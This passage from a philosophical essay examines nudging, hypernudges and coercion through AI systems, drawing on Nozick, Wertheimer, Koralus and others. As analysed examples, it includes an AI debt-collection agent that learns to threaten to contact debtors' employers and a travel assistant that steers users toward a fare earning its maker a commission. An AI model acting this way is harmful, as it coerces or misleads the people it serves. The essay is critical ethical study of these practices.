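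An influence can be undue even when it is open. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, and a guilt trip may be obvious to its victim. In their review, De Ridder and colleagues found that the effects of nudges do not depend on whether people know about them. They take this as a reason to worry less about nudging, since nudges can work in the open. But it also means that disclosing a harmful nudge may not make it less effective.

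### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

Many critics say that nudges manipulate people because they bypass reasoning. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. In his survey for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, revised in March 2026, Robert Noggle sorts most of their theories into three families.

Some accounts define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. Taken literally, this means producing behaviour without any deliberation, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. That would exclude guilt trips and nearly all nudges. Taken loosely, it means any non-rational influence, which would include dressing up for a job interview. One could count appropriate emotions as part of reason, but would then have to say which emotional appeals are appropriate, and the definition was supposed to explain that. Massimo Renzo avoids this difficulty by arguing that manipulators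 use a person's reasoning instead of bypassing it, intentionally getting her to respond badly to the reasons she has.

A second family of theories treats manipulation as trickery. The manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty mental state, which may be a false belief, an unwarranted emotion or misplaced attention. Iago, for example, uses a handkerchief to convince Othello that his wife is unfaithful. Noggle proposed in 1996 that attention is faulty when it dwells on something that matters little to the choice, and many commercial nudges direct attention in this way. Trickery does not explain nagging or peer pressure, because their targets may understand what is going on.

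Theories that treat manipulation as pressure start from cases like one that Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe, in which a doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that she needs it and could refuse, but she takes it to stay on good terms with him. Most defenders of this view claim only that some manipulation is pressure, so they still have to explain what pressure has in common with trickery. Noggle's recent answer is that both induce mistakes, since a tricked person gets something wrong and a pressured person acts against her own better judgement. Shlomo Cohen doubts that manipulation has any set of necessary and sufficient conditions.

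Anne Barnhill suggests identifying the feature that prompted the charge of manipulation and asking whether that sort of influence is objectionable, which doesn't require a definition of manipulation. This approach is useful for the travel assistant, which might exploit the consultant's haste, mislead her with the label "best for you", or ask again every time she declines. Only the label requires a factual correction. A pause would help with the haste, and a "don't ask again" button would help with the repeated requests.

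Bypassing reasoning, in the loose sense, does not make an influence undue. A smoker may learn nothing new from photographs of diseased lungs on a cigarette packet, but they can still help her give the danger of smoking the weight she thinks it deserves.

The philosopher Neil Levy argues that many nudges supply reasons. According to an article in The Philosophers' Magazine, he opposes a view that defenders and critics of nudging usually share. In this view, fast, automatic thinking produces a first response, which slow thinking can override. Only slow thinking deals in reasons, and nudges work on fast thinking. Levy replies that people also respond to evidence quickly and without reflection. When an employer enrols staff in a pension plan by default, the default suggests that someone informed thinks the plan suits most of them. When a surgeon says that 90 per cent of patients survive an operation,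 rather than that 10 per cent die, he hints that he considers it worth having. A patient who leans towards surgery because of the hint has responded to evidence of the surgeon's opinion.

This is a good defence of some nudges, but it works only when what they suggest is true. If the personnel department chose the plan because it suits most staff, the default is good evidence that the plan will suit a new employee. But the assistant's maker ticked the flexible fare because it earns a commission on that fare. A customer who takes the tick as advice is reasoning sensibly from a false signal, and her responsiveness to reasons makes her easier to mislead.

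### Serving the nudger

The commission makes the assistant look suspicious, but a nudge that benefits the nudger at the expense of the person nudged need not be undue, though many people would say it is. The Heart Attack Grill, a restaurant that is another example from the circle of *Nudge*, offers free 8,000-calorie burgers to anyone who weighs 350 pounds or more. The restaurant gains publicity and the customers' health suffers, but customers know from the name alone what they are getting and can weigh it up as well as they could before.

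Good intentions alone do not make a nudge acceptable. Noggle imagines a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. He may have been right to do so, but even though she benefits, it would have been better to help her without manipulation.

Benefit is also hard to measure. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, observes that nudges meant to correct flawed decisions rely on the same mental mechanisms that cause the flaws, and that nobody can call a decision flawed without a standard of correctness. Thaler and Sunstein say a nudge should leave people better off "as judged by themselves". If six months of nudging changed the consultant's judgement, it also changed the standard for measuring the benefit.

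The nudger's interests matter mostly because they help predict which way the nudge will push when another option, such as a cheaper fare, would suit the person being nudged better.

### Many nudges together

A nudge that is harmless once may do damage when repeated. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, gives the example of pensions. For much of the twentieth century, many European and American employees could expect a pension based on their final salary and had little to decide, so taking what they were given was a sensible habit. When reforms made people responsible for their own planning, the habit no longer suited them, and the old schemes had probably left them less able to adapt. Koralus argues that one should ask both whether a default suits employees now and how it affects their ability to cope when circumstances change. He does not conclude that employers should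 stop enrolling people by default.

Repetition is not always harmful. A man whose phone has reminded him to take a pill every evening for ten years has lost nothing he needs and can give his attention to other things. Alan Wertheimer similarly argued against Saghai that removing unimportant options can help people deliberate. Saghai agreed, and distinguished options that lead to further options from those that do not. Having fewer universities to choose from may rule out whole careers, a much greater loss than having fewer brands of toothpaste.

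Nor does harm require repetition. A surgeon's choice of words before an irreversible operation may influence a patient only once.

All five marks therefore have exceptions, and they are best treated as evidence. A nudge is undue when it impairs someone's ability to form preferences and lacks adequate justification, and the marks suggest where to look for the impairment. A hidden nudge may deprive people of information they would want, and a long series of defaults may deprive them of the experience they need to revise their views. How much justification is needed depends on the choice. Saghai argues that public health authorities need no special justification for interfering with inconsequential choices, but need a stronger one for interfering with the liberties that let people determine the broad shape of their own lives. On this view, a nudge that is tolerable when someone is buying a plane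 ticket may be undue when they are choosing a pension or voting.

### The defence that nudges are unavoidable

Sunstein thinks that general objections to nudging fail regardless of such details, because "both choice architecture and nudges are inevitable" (*The Ethics of Influence*, 2016, quoted by Koralus). A form has to have some default, and a canteen has to put something at eye level. A doctor who gives both the survival rate and the death rate has to give one first. An employer could avoid a pension default by requiring everyone to choose, but this is itself a small compulsion, and the order of the options might still sway people.

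In a survey, Noggle answers with a story about Jones, who is riding a crowded underground train to a job interview and cannot help bumping into other passengers. Jones bumps one of them, a rival for the job, out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was unavoidable, but that does not excuse bumping the rival off the train.

Koralus also replies that framing effects are less common than popular books suggest and that some fade with experience, so many decisions can be worded in several ways that produce about the same result. Sunstein's use of "architecture" includes influences that nobody designed, such as a sunny day or a full moon. Koralus compares this to calling the winding lanes of an old town urban planning. If the term is that wide, choice architecture is inevitable, but it does not follow that anyone has to design it to produce a particular choice.

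The defence does establish that a default is not undue merely because it is a default. The travel assistant has to list some fare first, but it does not have to choose the one that pays a commission, call it "best for you" or preselect it. Sunstein would accept this much, since he rejects nudges that serve illicit ends, asks officials to be transparent and opposes manipulation.

### How an AI system personalises a nudge

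A canteen manager chooses one layout for everybody and may keep it for years. Mills and Sætra (2022), in *The autonomous choice architect*, describe the manager's task as selecting, from a set of possible designs, the one most likely to achieve an objective. A machine can also do the task they describe.

They illustrate the change with a restaurant. At first it has a printed menu, arranged to sell the profitable dishes. Then it moves to an app that shows one menu until five o'clock and another in the evening. Finally, the company that owns it feeds its data about each customer into a learning system told to maximise long-term profit. Each customer now gets their own menu, and nobody in the company can explain why a particular customer got theirs.

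The legal scholar Karen Yeung called this kind of influence a "hypernudge" in 2017. It works as a loop:

1. The system builds a profile of a person from data such as past purchases, location and time of day.
2. It predicts how she would respond to each available design.
3. It selects and displays the design with the best predicted result.
4. It observes what she does.
5. It adds her response to the profile, adjusts its predictions and begins again.

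In symbols, the selection step looks like this:

d* = argmax P(g | d, x), taken over all designs d in D

Here *D* is the set of designs, *x* is everything the system has recorded about the person, and *g* is the response its operator wants. The chosen design, *d\**, is the one that makes *g* most probable. The formula has no term for why she responds or whether she would approve if she knew. The loop runs without such terms, though an operator could add them.

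No human manager could work at this scale. Mills and Sætra cite a 2015 report that Facebook selected about 300 posts a day for each user's news feed from around 1,500 candidates.

A conversational assistant has still more to select from, because it composes the options as it goes. If the consultant types "Which ticket should I get to Lyon?", it can frame the choice as one of price, comfort or risk. It can mention the one meeting that moved last year and leave out the eleven that did not. Everything it tells her may be true, but Noggle's survey notes that even a purely informative nudge might manipulate through the choice of what to include, and in a conversation she has no list to check for what is missing. She can, however, ask why the assistant recommends a fare or tell it to argue for the cheapest one, neither of which she can do with a ticked box.

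### What personalisation changes

Personalisation undermines the usual way of judging whether people can resist a nudge. Faden and Beauchamp, whose work Saghai builds on, recognised that some people resist more easily than others, and suggested that public policy use the average person as the standard. That is reasonable for a canteen, but Mills and Sætra describe shopping systems that could learn when in the month a customer tends to splurge and time their offers to match. The average customer might easily ignore such an offer, but the system sends it to a particular customer because it predicts that she won't. If she does ignore it, the system learns from the refusal and tries a different nudge. She may be able to reject each nudge but not to avoid being nudged, so the ease of resisting any one of them no longer shows that she can choose freely. If de Ridder and colleagues are right, a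 firm preference should still protect her, so the danger is greatest where her preferences are weak or unformed.

Personalisation reduces transparency even more. Bovens's watchful customer can inspect the canteen shelf because everyone sees the same one, but a watchful user of a personalised app sees only her own screen and cannot tell what it would have shown somebody else. Koralus points out that this also weakens public scrutiny. If one person gets warnings about sugar and her neighbour does not, they have no shared experience to discuss or complain about. An operator could still disclose the policy, but the disclosure might be only a general notice that the system may contain nudges, which Koralus compares to the cookie banners on European websites. Jongepier and Klenk, in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), likewise say that personalisation and opacity aggravate online manipulation.

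A nudge can be personalised without bypassing reasoning, just as a good teacher chooses the explanation that a particular pupil will follow. The problem arises when a system selects nudges only by how people respond, because responses do not separate people's preferences from their weaknesses, as Burr and colleagues observed of clicks. The philosopher Claudia Mills has similarly described human manipulators as people who treat reasons as "causal levers".

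Philosophers disagree about whether a system with no intentions can manipulate anyone. Some hold that manipulation requires intent, so a machine can at most do something like it. Michael Klenk argues that influence is manipulative if the influencer disregards whether the method reveals reasons to the person influenced, and by that standard the loop above could manipulate. The answer makes little difference to the consultant's capacity to form preferences, because her reasoning suffers equally either way, but it matters more for blame. Mills and Sætra insist that people remain responsible, because people program the system, decide where to use it, set its objective, choose which features it may vary and shape the data it learns from.

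Personalisation can make a nudge better serve the interests of the person being nudged. Koralus cites research in which warning labels on sugary drinks had only a small effect on people with poor self-control, whom they were supposed to help, and a stronger effect on people who did not need them and disliked them. Sunstein hopes that AI could solve such problems by fitting the nudge to the person. Koralus asks whose agent the AI would be. Hardly anyone would pay for an assistant that showed her gruesome warnings she disliked, so nudges of this sort require somebody else to control the assistant. Personalisation makes a nudge serve its objective better, which helps the person only if the objective is hers and otherwise makes matters worse.

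AI's most serious effect is on how nudges accumulate. Ordinary nudges come from many sources and push in different directions. A baker puts cakes in the window, while the surgery next door has a poster about sugar. An assistant that handles someone's travel, meals and money can push in one direction across all of them. Koralus argues that people discover what they value partly by making decisions, so an assistant involved in many of those decisions may come to influence the standards by which its user judges her options, including whether to give up the assistant.

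### Asking instead of nudging

Koralus proposes that AI systems should help people decide by asking them questions. His model is the philosophy tutor, who makes sure that a student has faced the main questions about a subject but accepts answers that differ from the tutor's own. Koralus calls the goal "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek word for questioning. A person's judgement is in equilibrium if she would keep it whichever of an appropriate range of questions she considered. She does not have to consider them all, as long as she responds to any that come up.

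Koralus gives the example of a hurried customer who uses a food delivery app to order fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby. He would order the same meal if he stopped to think about nutrition and delivery times. But when the app displays a large banner with the most popular dish in the area, he orders that instead because he is afraid of missing out. He would not accept that fear as a reason if he thought about it. The banner is in plain view and easy to ignore, and the designer may sincerely want to please customers, so checking whether the nudge is hidden, hard to ignore or ill-intended would miss this fault. Koralus's test detects it by applying the standard for a well-reasoned preference.

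An assistant built on this model might ask the consultant how often her meetings moved last year, or whether she would pay the difference out of her own pocket. Her answers could lead her to choose either fare.

Koralus concedes that questions can also manipulate. For example, "What if your meeting moves and you are stuck in Lyon overnight?" can have the same effect as a warning label. He therefore requires that the system aim at the truth and that its questions come from the shared practice of communities of inquirers. Users would own their systems, keep their deliberations private and choose which communities to join. He presents these as design requirements and admits that meeting them poses significant conceptual and technical problems.

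A system that met them would still involve choice architecture, because someone or something has to decide which question comes first. Koralus also accepts that endless questions would paralyse people, so the system would have to leave many choices to habit or default and decide which ones are worth discussing. To do this well, it would need the same detailed knowledge of its user that a hypernudge exploits. Much would then depend on who controls the system and what it is designed to achieve. If the travel assistant's maker still earned a commission on flexible fares, it would have as much reason to favour the question about being stuck in Lyon as it had to tick the box.

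## Coercion through an AI system

A ticked box leaves the consultant free to choose the cheap fare. Suppose her firm announces that it will not reimburse anyone who unticks it. She can still choose the cheap fare, but she would have to pay for the ticket herself. The firm has gone from nudging her to threatening her, and if she has no acceptable alternative to giving in, it has coerced her. Most philosophers who try to define coercion precisely start from a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick.

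### Nozick's conditions

Thomas Aquinas, Thomas Hobbes and most later writers associated coercion with force, punishment and the power of the state. Nozick concentrated on proposals that change what a person has reason to do. In the simplified version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, a party P coerces a person Q if and only if:

- P aims to keep Q from doing some action A.
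- P communicates a claim to Q.
- According to the claim, if Q does A, P will bring about a consequence that makes doing A less desirable to Q than not doing it.
- Q finds the claim credible.
- Q does not do A.
- Part of Q's reason for not doing A is to make that consequence less likely.

The firm meets these conditions if the consultant leaves the box ticked to protect her money, but not if she would have left it ticked out of habit, because the threat is then not part of her reason. If she unticks the box and pays for the ticket herself, the firm has only attempted to coerce her. Most theorists agree that a threat has to succeed to count as coercion. This requirement makes sense for deciding whether to excuse someone for what she did under threat. It is less helpful for judging a system that sends the same threat to a thousand employees, because the verdict would vary with how willing each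 employee was to resist.

### Threats, warnings and offers

As they stand, the conditions also fit some warnings and offers. Loi, Hauser and Christen (2020), in *Highway to (Digital) Surveillance*, apply the conditions to insurers that set premiums using data from cars, fitness trackers and social media. They add that P's decision must make Q's options worse from Q's point of view, and that P must intend the consequence to make A less desirable.

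The requirement about intention comes from Nozick's example of a factory owner who tells workers that the factory will close if they vote for a union. His statement is a warning if the factory would lose money on union terms and he would close it for that reason. The same statement is a threat if he has no conclusive reason to close the factory except to deter them from voting for the union.

The requirement that Q's options become worse excludes offers. A travel agent who offers a holiday for a price is also proposing to withhold it from anyone who does not pay, so the form of a proposal does not show whether it is a threat or an offer. The usual test compares the outcome the recipient likes less with a baseline, the situation she would otherwise be in. A robber makes a threat because a victim who keeps her wallet will be harmed, which leaves her worse off than normal. The travel agent makes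 an offer, since a customer who does not pay gets no holiday but is no worse off than usual.

*Payment in challenge studies* applies similar reasoning to research in which scientists deliberately infect paid volunteers. Offering money gives the volunteers another option and leaves them free to decline, so it does not by itself coerce them.

### The beaten slave

The test works only if there is a settled view of what the recipient could otherwise expect. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every morning, regardless of what the slave does. One day the owner proposes to skip the next beating if and only if the slave performs some task.

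The owner's proposal to skip a morning's beating is an offer when compared with what usually happens, since it would be an improvement, but a threat when compared with what ought to happen, since nobody should beat or own the man. If only what usually happens counted, a person could turn threats into offers by keeping up a wrong for long enough.

Nozick's solution was to use the baseline the recipient prefers when the two differ. The slave would prefer a life in which nobody beats him, so he is being threatened. Michael Gorr asked why the recipient's preference should matter only when the baselines differ. But if the preferred baseline always applied, a customer who would prefer free electricity could claim she was being coerced whenever the company threatened to cut her off for not paying.

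### Wertheimer's two questions

In *Coercion* (1987), Alan Wertheimer based his account on the moral baseline. He asked whether a proposal is wrongful, meaning that refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be, usually because her rights would be violated. He also asked whether the proposal leaves her no reasonable choice but to give in.

The second question excludes trivial threats and also requires a moral judgement. Kiener illustrates this in *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone threatened with the loss of her flowers unless she kills a person is not morally permitted to give in, but someone threatened with the loss of an arm unless she damages a car probably is.

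Wertheimer's account explains why coercion invalidates consent, but it excludes some cases that look coercive. A police officer who tells an armed man to drop his gun or be shot seems to coerce him, even if the officer is right to do so. Loi and colleagues cite a similar objection about a justly imprisoned man who will lose his entertainment privileges if he tries to escape. He has no right to the privileges, but he still faces a threat. They also assume that, health cover aside, most clients have no moral right to private insurance at a given price. By Wertheimer's test, an insurer who raised premiums for clients who refused surveillance would then rarely be threatening them, so Loi and colleagues use the statistical baseline instead.

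Nozick and Wertheimer disagree less than they seem to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer accepted that several baselines are useful and that which one to use depends on what is at issue. Nozick's conditions are well suited to determining whether a threat caused someone's choice, while Wertheimer's questions are better for deciding whether anyone may hold that person to the choice.

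### Hard bargains

A person can also lack a good alternative when nobody has threatened her. *Coercion* (2026), a university handout, gives Harry Frankfurt's example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off, but he has only made them a worse offer. If they badly need his goods and nobody else sells them, he can drive a hard bargain, in which they gain something by agreeing but he keeps most of the benefit.

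David Zimmerman argued that some such offers are coercive. In one case, an employer offers a destitute man on an island a job that pays barely enough to live on. If the employer is also stopping him from building a boat to reach the mainland, Zimmerman compares the offer with the life the man could have had there, and by that baseline the offer is coercive. One can reply that the employer coerces the man by stopping him from building the boat, and that the wage offer only exploits the result.

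Joel Feinberg went further, holding that an offer can be coercive even if the person making it did nothing to cause the other's predicament. His example is a millionaire who will pay for a child's life-saving treatment only if the mother has sex with him. Joan McGregor likewise counts superior bargaining power as coercive if the weaker party has nowhere else to go and the stronger party influences whether she suffers some serious evil and takes advantage of this.

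Here, a hard bargain counts as coercion only if the stronger party also threatens the weaker one or has blocked her alternatives. The distinction matters because the remedy for a threat is to withdraw it, while the remedy for a hard bargain is to give the weaker party another option. It is less useful for describing what she experiences. Serena Olsaretti holds that anyone who acts because she has no acceptable alternative acts involuntarily, whether a gunman or a market has put her in that position.

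### Whether an AI system can coerce

Kiener notes that almost all theorists take coercion to require a person or group. A flood may leave a family no choice except to abandon their house, but it does not coerce them. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, accordingly treat AI systems as a means of coercion and whoever sets a system's constraints as the coercer. They compare this to an abusive partner who limits what someone can do with her bank account. The partner is coercing her even though the bank's systems do the blocking.

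The coercer is harder to identify when nobody chose the threat. Suppose a lender instructs an AI agent to collect as much overdue debt as it can. The agent tries thousands of messages, and debtors pay fastest when it threatens to contact their employers. A debtor who gets this message pays out of fear, but nobody at the company wrote it or knows about it.

The message is credible, and the debtor gives in because of it, but Nozick's conditions about aims and intentions may not be met. If selecting messages by their results counts as having an aim, the agent has coerced the debtor. Otherwise, on Nozick's account, nobody has, at least until someone at the company notices the message and lets it continue. From then on, the company is using the threat as its own.

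Some writers avoid the problem by dropping the requirement of intention. *The ‘empty choice’*, a sociological study of medical research in sub-Saharan Africa, discusses "structural coercion", an idea that comes from research on poor Americans. Without universal health care, they may join medical trials because these are among the few sources of treatment and income open to them. Nobody threatens them, and they may fully understand the trial. The term draws attention to pressures we would miss if we looked only for threats. But it also covers cases in which no one person could withdraw the pressure, and it makes coercion difficult to distinguish from a hard bargain.

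As with manipulation, intention matters mostly for deciding whom to blame. The debtor has the same options whether or not anyone intended to coerce them, so a stakeholder can lose control over a choice even without a coercer.

### Work software that withholds shifts

Many firms now use software to do part of a manager's job, a practice known as algorithmic management. In *The Birth of AI-driven Nudges*, Nyman distinguishes systems that reward and sanction workers from systems that only steer them with personalised recommendations. An app that suggests a Sunday shift to a courier is nudging her, but if it cuts her hours for declining, it is sanctioning her, even if the suggestion was worded in a friendly way.

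Suppose the courier has worked about thirty hours a week for a year. She declines two Sunday night shifts, and the following week the app offers her twelve hours. The company has never announced a penalty, but other couriers tell her the same thing has happened to them, and from then on she accepts every shift.

Nozick's conditions require P to communicate a claim, and the company has not put one into words. Still, people whose power and wishes are well known from past demonstrations can often get their way without an explicit threat, and a consistent pattern of lost hours may communicate the claim just as well as a written statement. The couriers could also be wrong about why they lost hours. If demand fell that week, a courier who gives in is responding to a threat that nobody made. Someone with access to the scheduling software could test this by changing only her record of refusals and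 checking whether the software offers her different shifts.

If refusals do reduce her hours, we next need to establish why. The company may give popular shifts to reliable couriers because unfilled shifts lose it customers. Her lost hours would then resemble the closing of the unprofitable factory, a consequence the company has independent reason to bring about. If it also cuts the hours of couriers whose refusals cost it nothing, to teach them to accept, it is threatening them. Compared with the statistical baseline of thirty hours, she is worse off in both cases.

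Wertheimer's questions may lead to a different answer. If her contract promises no minimum hours, she may have no right to thirty, and the company does not wrong her just by offering twelve. But it probably wrongs her if it cuts her hours because she refused to ride on an icy road or skip a legally required rest. Whether she has a reasonable alternative depends on her savings and what other work she can find.

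Employers often make this kind of appeal to rights. *Coercive wage offers* (Zimmerman, 1981) reports that Nozick later argued that employers do not coerce workers who must choose between a badly paid job and starvation, since the employers act within their rights. Zimmerman objects that this makes coercion an essentially moral concept. On his view, the courier could show that the company had coerced her without first establishing what it owed her.

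### An essential service that requires consent

Suppose the only clinic within a hundred kilometres starts using an AI system to record and analyse every consultation, and treats only patients who agree to it. One patient dislikes the idea but needs insulin, so she agrees.

Setting a condition is not enough to make the clinic coercive. For example, a clinic that insists on knowing a patient's allergies before prescribing is not coercing her. *Distinguishing appropriate from inappropriate conditions on research participation* argues that desperate patients can still choose voluntarily when they accept unwelcome conditions because a trial is their only hope of treatment. It also points out that essentially every voluntary agreement comes with conditions.

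By Wertheimer's test, whether the clinic coerces the patient depends largely on what it owes her. If she is entitled to treatment without the recording, as she might be in a public health service, then refusing to treat her would leave her worse off than she ought to be. She cannot reasonably go without insulin, so the clinic has coerced her. If the clinic is a private business that owes her nothing, it has driven a hard bargain but has not coerced her. McGregor would call that coercive too, and so might Zimmerman if the owner had bought up the neighbouring clinics and closed them.

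The statistical baseline gives a strange result here, because it can classify the same form differently for two patients who both need insulin. A patient whom the clinic has treated for ten years without recording her is now worse off than she could expect, so for her the new form may be a threat. A patient who moved to the area last week has lost nothing and receives an offer. The moral baseline is more useful in this case, because both patients are complaining about what the clinic may ask of someone who cannot go elsewhere.

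The clinic's purpose also matters. If it cannot treat patients safely without the system, the condition is part of the treatment. If it could treat them just as well without it and refuses only to get recordings it can sell, it is using their need for insulin to obtain something unrelated to their care.

People can also lose the alternatives to a service without anyone threatening them. Loi and colleagues argue that ordinary offers could leave an insurance market with no option that protects privacy. For example, an insurer might offer a discount to drivers who let it track them. Careful drivers accept, so the drivers who decline are on average more likely to crash, and their premiums rise. More of them then accept tracking, until untracked policies are no longer worth selling, even though each driver responded only to an offer or a warning. Loi and colleagues add that sharing the data makes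 clients easier to coerce later.

### Constraints that users cannot change

In the last case, someone asks her AI assistant to buy meat and it refuses, because its developer built in a rule against buying it. Steingrüber and Baum use this example to examine who should choose such rules. They compare what they call the epistocratic approach, in which experts in ethics choose, with the democratic approach, in which the people affected by the system choose.

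Users often cannot argue a system out of such a constraint. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, examines this problem for organisations that take advice from commercial language models. The vendor trains a model to follow its standards, and the customer can then change the instructions but not the training. Park represents the vendor's constraint as a budget, κ, which limits how far the model's recommendations can move from their starting point. If the model recommends one of two options with probability *p* under neutral wording, getting it to favour the other requires at least

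κ = ½ ln(0.5 / *p*) + ½ ln(0.5 / (1 − *p*))

This is about 0.51 when *p* is 0.9, 1.61 when it is 0.99 and 2.76 when it is 0.999. The budget must therefore be much larger before any instruction can reverse the advice of a model that starts out almost certain.

Park tested models on 20 business decisions and compared versions of Meta's Llama from before and after this training. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation, even when circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic were at least about as rigid, but the evidence that this training is the cause is indirect because the companies don't release versions from before it. A manager can still ignore rigid advice, but a shopper whose assistant handles the purchase may find it harder to get around a refusal.

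The refusal does not fit Nozick's conditions well, because the developer makes the shopper no proposal. The developer blocks the purchase, as a locked door would, rather than threatening a consequence if she buys meat. *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (Anderson, 2010) criticises the focus on proposals and identifies coercion with the power to enforce one's decisions about what others do, by force as well as by threats. Steingrüber and Baum likewise describe coercive power as the power to restrict people's freedom to act as they desire. They argue that anyone who defends the democratic approach as a protection against coercion must establish four claims.

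Steingrüber and Baum think an AI system's built-in constraints can in principle coerce users, depending on background conditions, above all monopoly. Suppose a shopping assistant refuses to buy meat. If the assistant is the standard way to shop, by law or in practice, the user may be unable to get meat without great difficulty. If she can easily use another assistant or go to the butcher, the refusal coerces her no more than a vegan supermarket does. The number of providers doesn't settle whether she is coerced, because ten assistants that all refuse to buy meat restrict her as much as one would. Switching assistants may also mean giving up years of stored information.

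**This coercion would be unjustified.** The argument is that coercion needs a justification, and that developers cannot supply one by proving their values correct, since reasonable people disagree about values and about whether moral facts exist. Steingrüber and Baum notice a tension, because the argument depends on being fairly certain that coercion is wrong while being uncertain about other moral claims. They suggest that people may reasonably be surer of some moral claims than of others.

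A developer might also justify a constraint without being certain of the moral view behind it. One rule for acting under moral uncertainty, "maximise expected choiceworthiness", is to multiply the value that each moral view assigns to an action by the probability that the view is correct, add the results, and choose the action with the highest total. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that buying meat is seriously wrong, with a value of −10, and a 60 per cent chance that it is fine and that refusing to buy it is an annoying interference, with a value of −3. Buying scores 0.4 × (−10) = −4, while refusing scores 0.6 × (−3) = −1.8. Under this rule, the developer should build in the refusal, even though it thinks that buying meat is probably fine. The result depends heavily on the values assigned. A user who thought the interference twice as bad would score refusing at −3.6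 and still favour it, but one who thought it three times as bad would score it at −5.4 and favour buying.

A democratic choice of constraints might make the coercion legitimate, even for those who lose the vote, if everyone affected has a say. It would not restore the losers' options, since an outvoted meat-eater still could not get the assistant to buy her a steak. Steingrüber and Baum raise two further difficulties. First, any voting procedure rests on values such as equality, which some of those affected might reasonably reject, so the procedure needs a separate justification. Second, people who disagree deeply may agree only on a few minimal rules, and any rules the developer adds to make the system work safely would lack democratic approval.

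The claim that experts could not prevent the coercion is doubtful. A government could keep several assistants with different constraints available for every purpose, so that users could avoid constraints they reject, no matter who wrote them. Experts might also justify their constraints with a rule like the one above.

Steingrüber and Baum conclude that neither approach is likely to be enough on its own, and favour combining expert judgement with public participation and safeguards against monopoly. Competition would remove the coercion, whereas a vote could at most justify it. But competition does not suit constraints that protect other people. If one assistant refuses to help someone forge a prescription, a rival that agrees to help defeats the purpose of the rule. Society needs a justification for such constraints that holds even when users cannot avoid them.

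Even with competition, the developer can also change the rules. Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, argues that developers dominate users when they hold power over them that the users cannot control. A developer can dominate users without threatening them or interfering with what they do. An assistant may buy whatever its owner asks for today, but if its developer can stop it from buying meat tomorrow without answering to anyone, she depends on the developer's goodwill. Whether this is a serious loss of freedom again depends on how easily she could leave.

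### How coercion can damage preferences

The courier, the patient and the meat-eater may all know exactly what they want. Loi and colleagues observe that this makes coercion more puzzling than deception, which gives people false beliefs, or manipulation, which leads them to act on preferences that are not their own. Someone who hands her wallet to a robber may be well informed and sincerely value her life above her money. The robber has removed the option she liked best, keeping both, without changing her preferences.

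Some threats disrupt reasoning directly. People in grave danger may panic and act in ways that do not follow from their considered desires. Frankfurt thought that a threat coerces only if the desire to escape the penalty is so strong that the victim would act on it whether or not she thought it reasonable. But many people respond to threats calmly. A courier who accepts a Sunday shift because she would otherwise lose hours has reasoned well about bad options.

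A single threat can therefore take away someone's freedom without damaging her capacity to form preferences. Prolonged coercion is more likely to damage that capacity, because people begin to hide what they want, adapt to what the coercer allows, or stop thinking about what the coercer has ruled out.

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran called hiding one's wants under social pressure "preference falsification". John Stuart Mill had similarly written in *On Liberty* (1859) that social intolerance "roots out no opinions, but induces men to disguise them". At first, disguise affects only what people express. If a courier wants her Sundays free but accepts every Sunday shift under pressure, software that learns from her record will offer her more Sunday shifts.

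The effect on how people form preferences comes later. Kuran argued that people who hide what they want also hide what they know, which leaves others with fewer facts and arguments to form their own views with. If no courier admits to hating Sunday work, a new recruit will not hear how it affects family life, and the couriers as a group may appear to want Sunday work even though few of them do.

Hiding a preference can also protect it. A dissident who pretends to agree in public and argues with friends at home may reason better than a neighbour who never had to think about politics, but only if she has somewhere to speak freely. The clinic's recordings threaten that freedom more than the courier's lost hours do, because a patient who knows that the system is listening may not tell even her doctor how much she drinks. Loi and colleagues hold that surveillance makes it harder for people to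 act spontaneously and authentically, even if nobody coerced them into accepting it.

After a year of Sunday shifts, the courier might say that she likes them because the roads are quiet. She may have discovered that quiet roads suit her, but her liking for the shifts could also be an adaptive preference, like that of the employee who embraced unpaid overtime for fear of dismissal. Wanting the shifts would spare her the discomfort of giving in every week.

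An open threat may be less likely to produce such a change than a hidden one. Robbery victims, for example, do not start wanting to give up their wallets. Someone who knows who is threatening her can distinguish what she wants to do from what she has to do, and can resent the person responsible. A courier whose hours fall without explanation has less to resent and more reason to look for the explanation in her own tastes. If this conjecture about hidden penalties is right, announcing a penalty could protect workers' judgement even if the penalty stayed the same.

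Nozick briefly considered a case in which earlier coercion has put an action so far out of reach that Q, the person coerced, no longer thinks of it. He did not settle whether P, the coercer, has coerced Q into not doing it. By his own conditions the answer seems to be no, because avoiding the penalty must be part of Q's reason, and Q is not reasoning about the action at all. This is a serious gap for judging AI systems, since coercion would stop meeting his conditions once people had forgotten there was anything to resist.

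The shopping assistant could have this effect. Its first users remember buying meat and complain about the refusal. Someone who grows up with the assistant as the standard way to shop may never have compared a meal with meat to one without. Like the traveller who never sees the night train, she would have had no chance to form a preference for meat, so the developer would not have suppressed one.

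People also stop considering some options without losing anything. An honest customer does not consider shoplifting each time she enters a shop, and laws against theft make many of her other choices possible by letting her keep what she buys. Losing sight of an option does more harm when it would have mattered to her and there was no good reason to exclude it, or when she has no way of finding out that it was excluded. If the assistant displays a refusal and the reason for it, she learns that other people buy meat and that somebody has decided she may not. If it just leaves meat out of the search results, she doesn't learn that there is a decision she could object to.

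## The argument that undue influence defeats rational control

A shopper whose assistant leaves meat out of every search may truthfully say that it buys whatever she asks for. The travel consultant can say the same about her flexible tickets. If control meant getting what one asks for, both women would have as much of it as anyone could want. The argument that they may still lack rational control runs as follows:

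1. Stakeholders have rational control over an AI system in some matter only if the system answers to their well-reasoned preferences about it.
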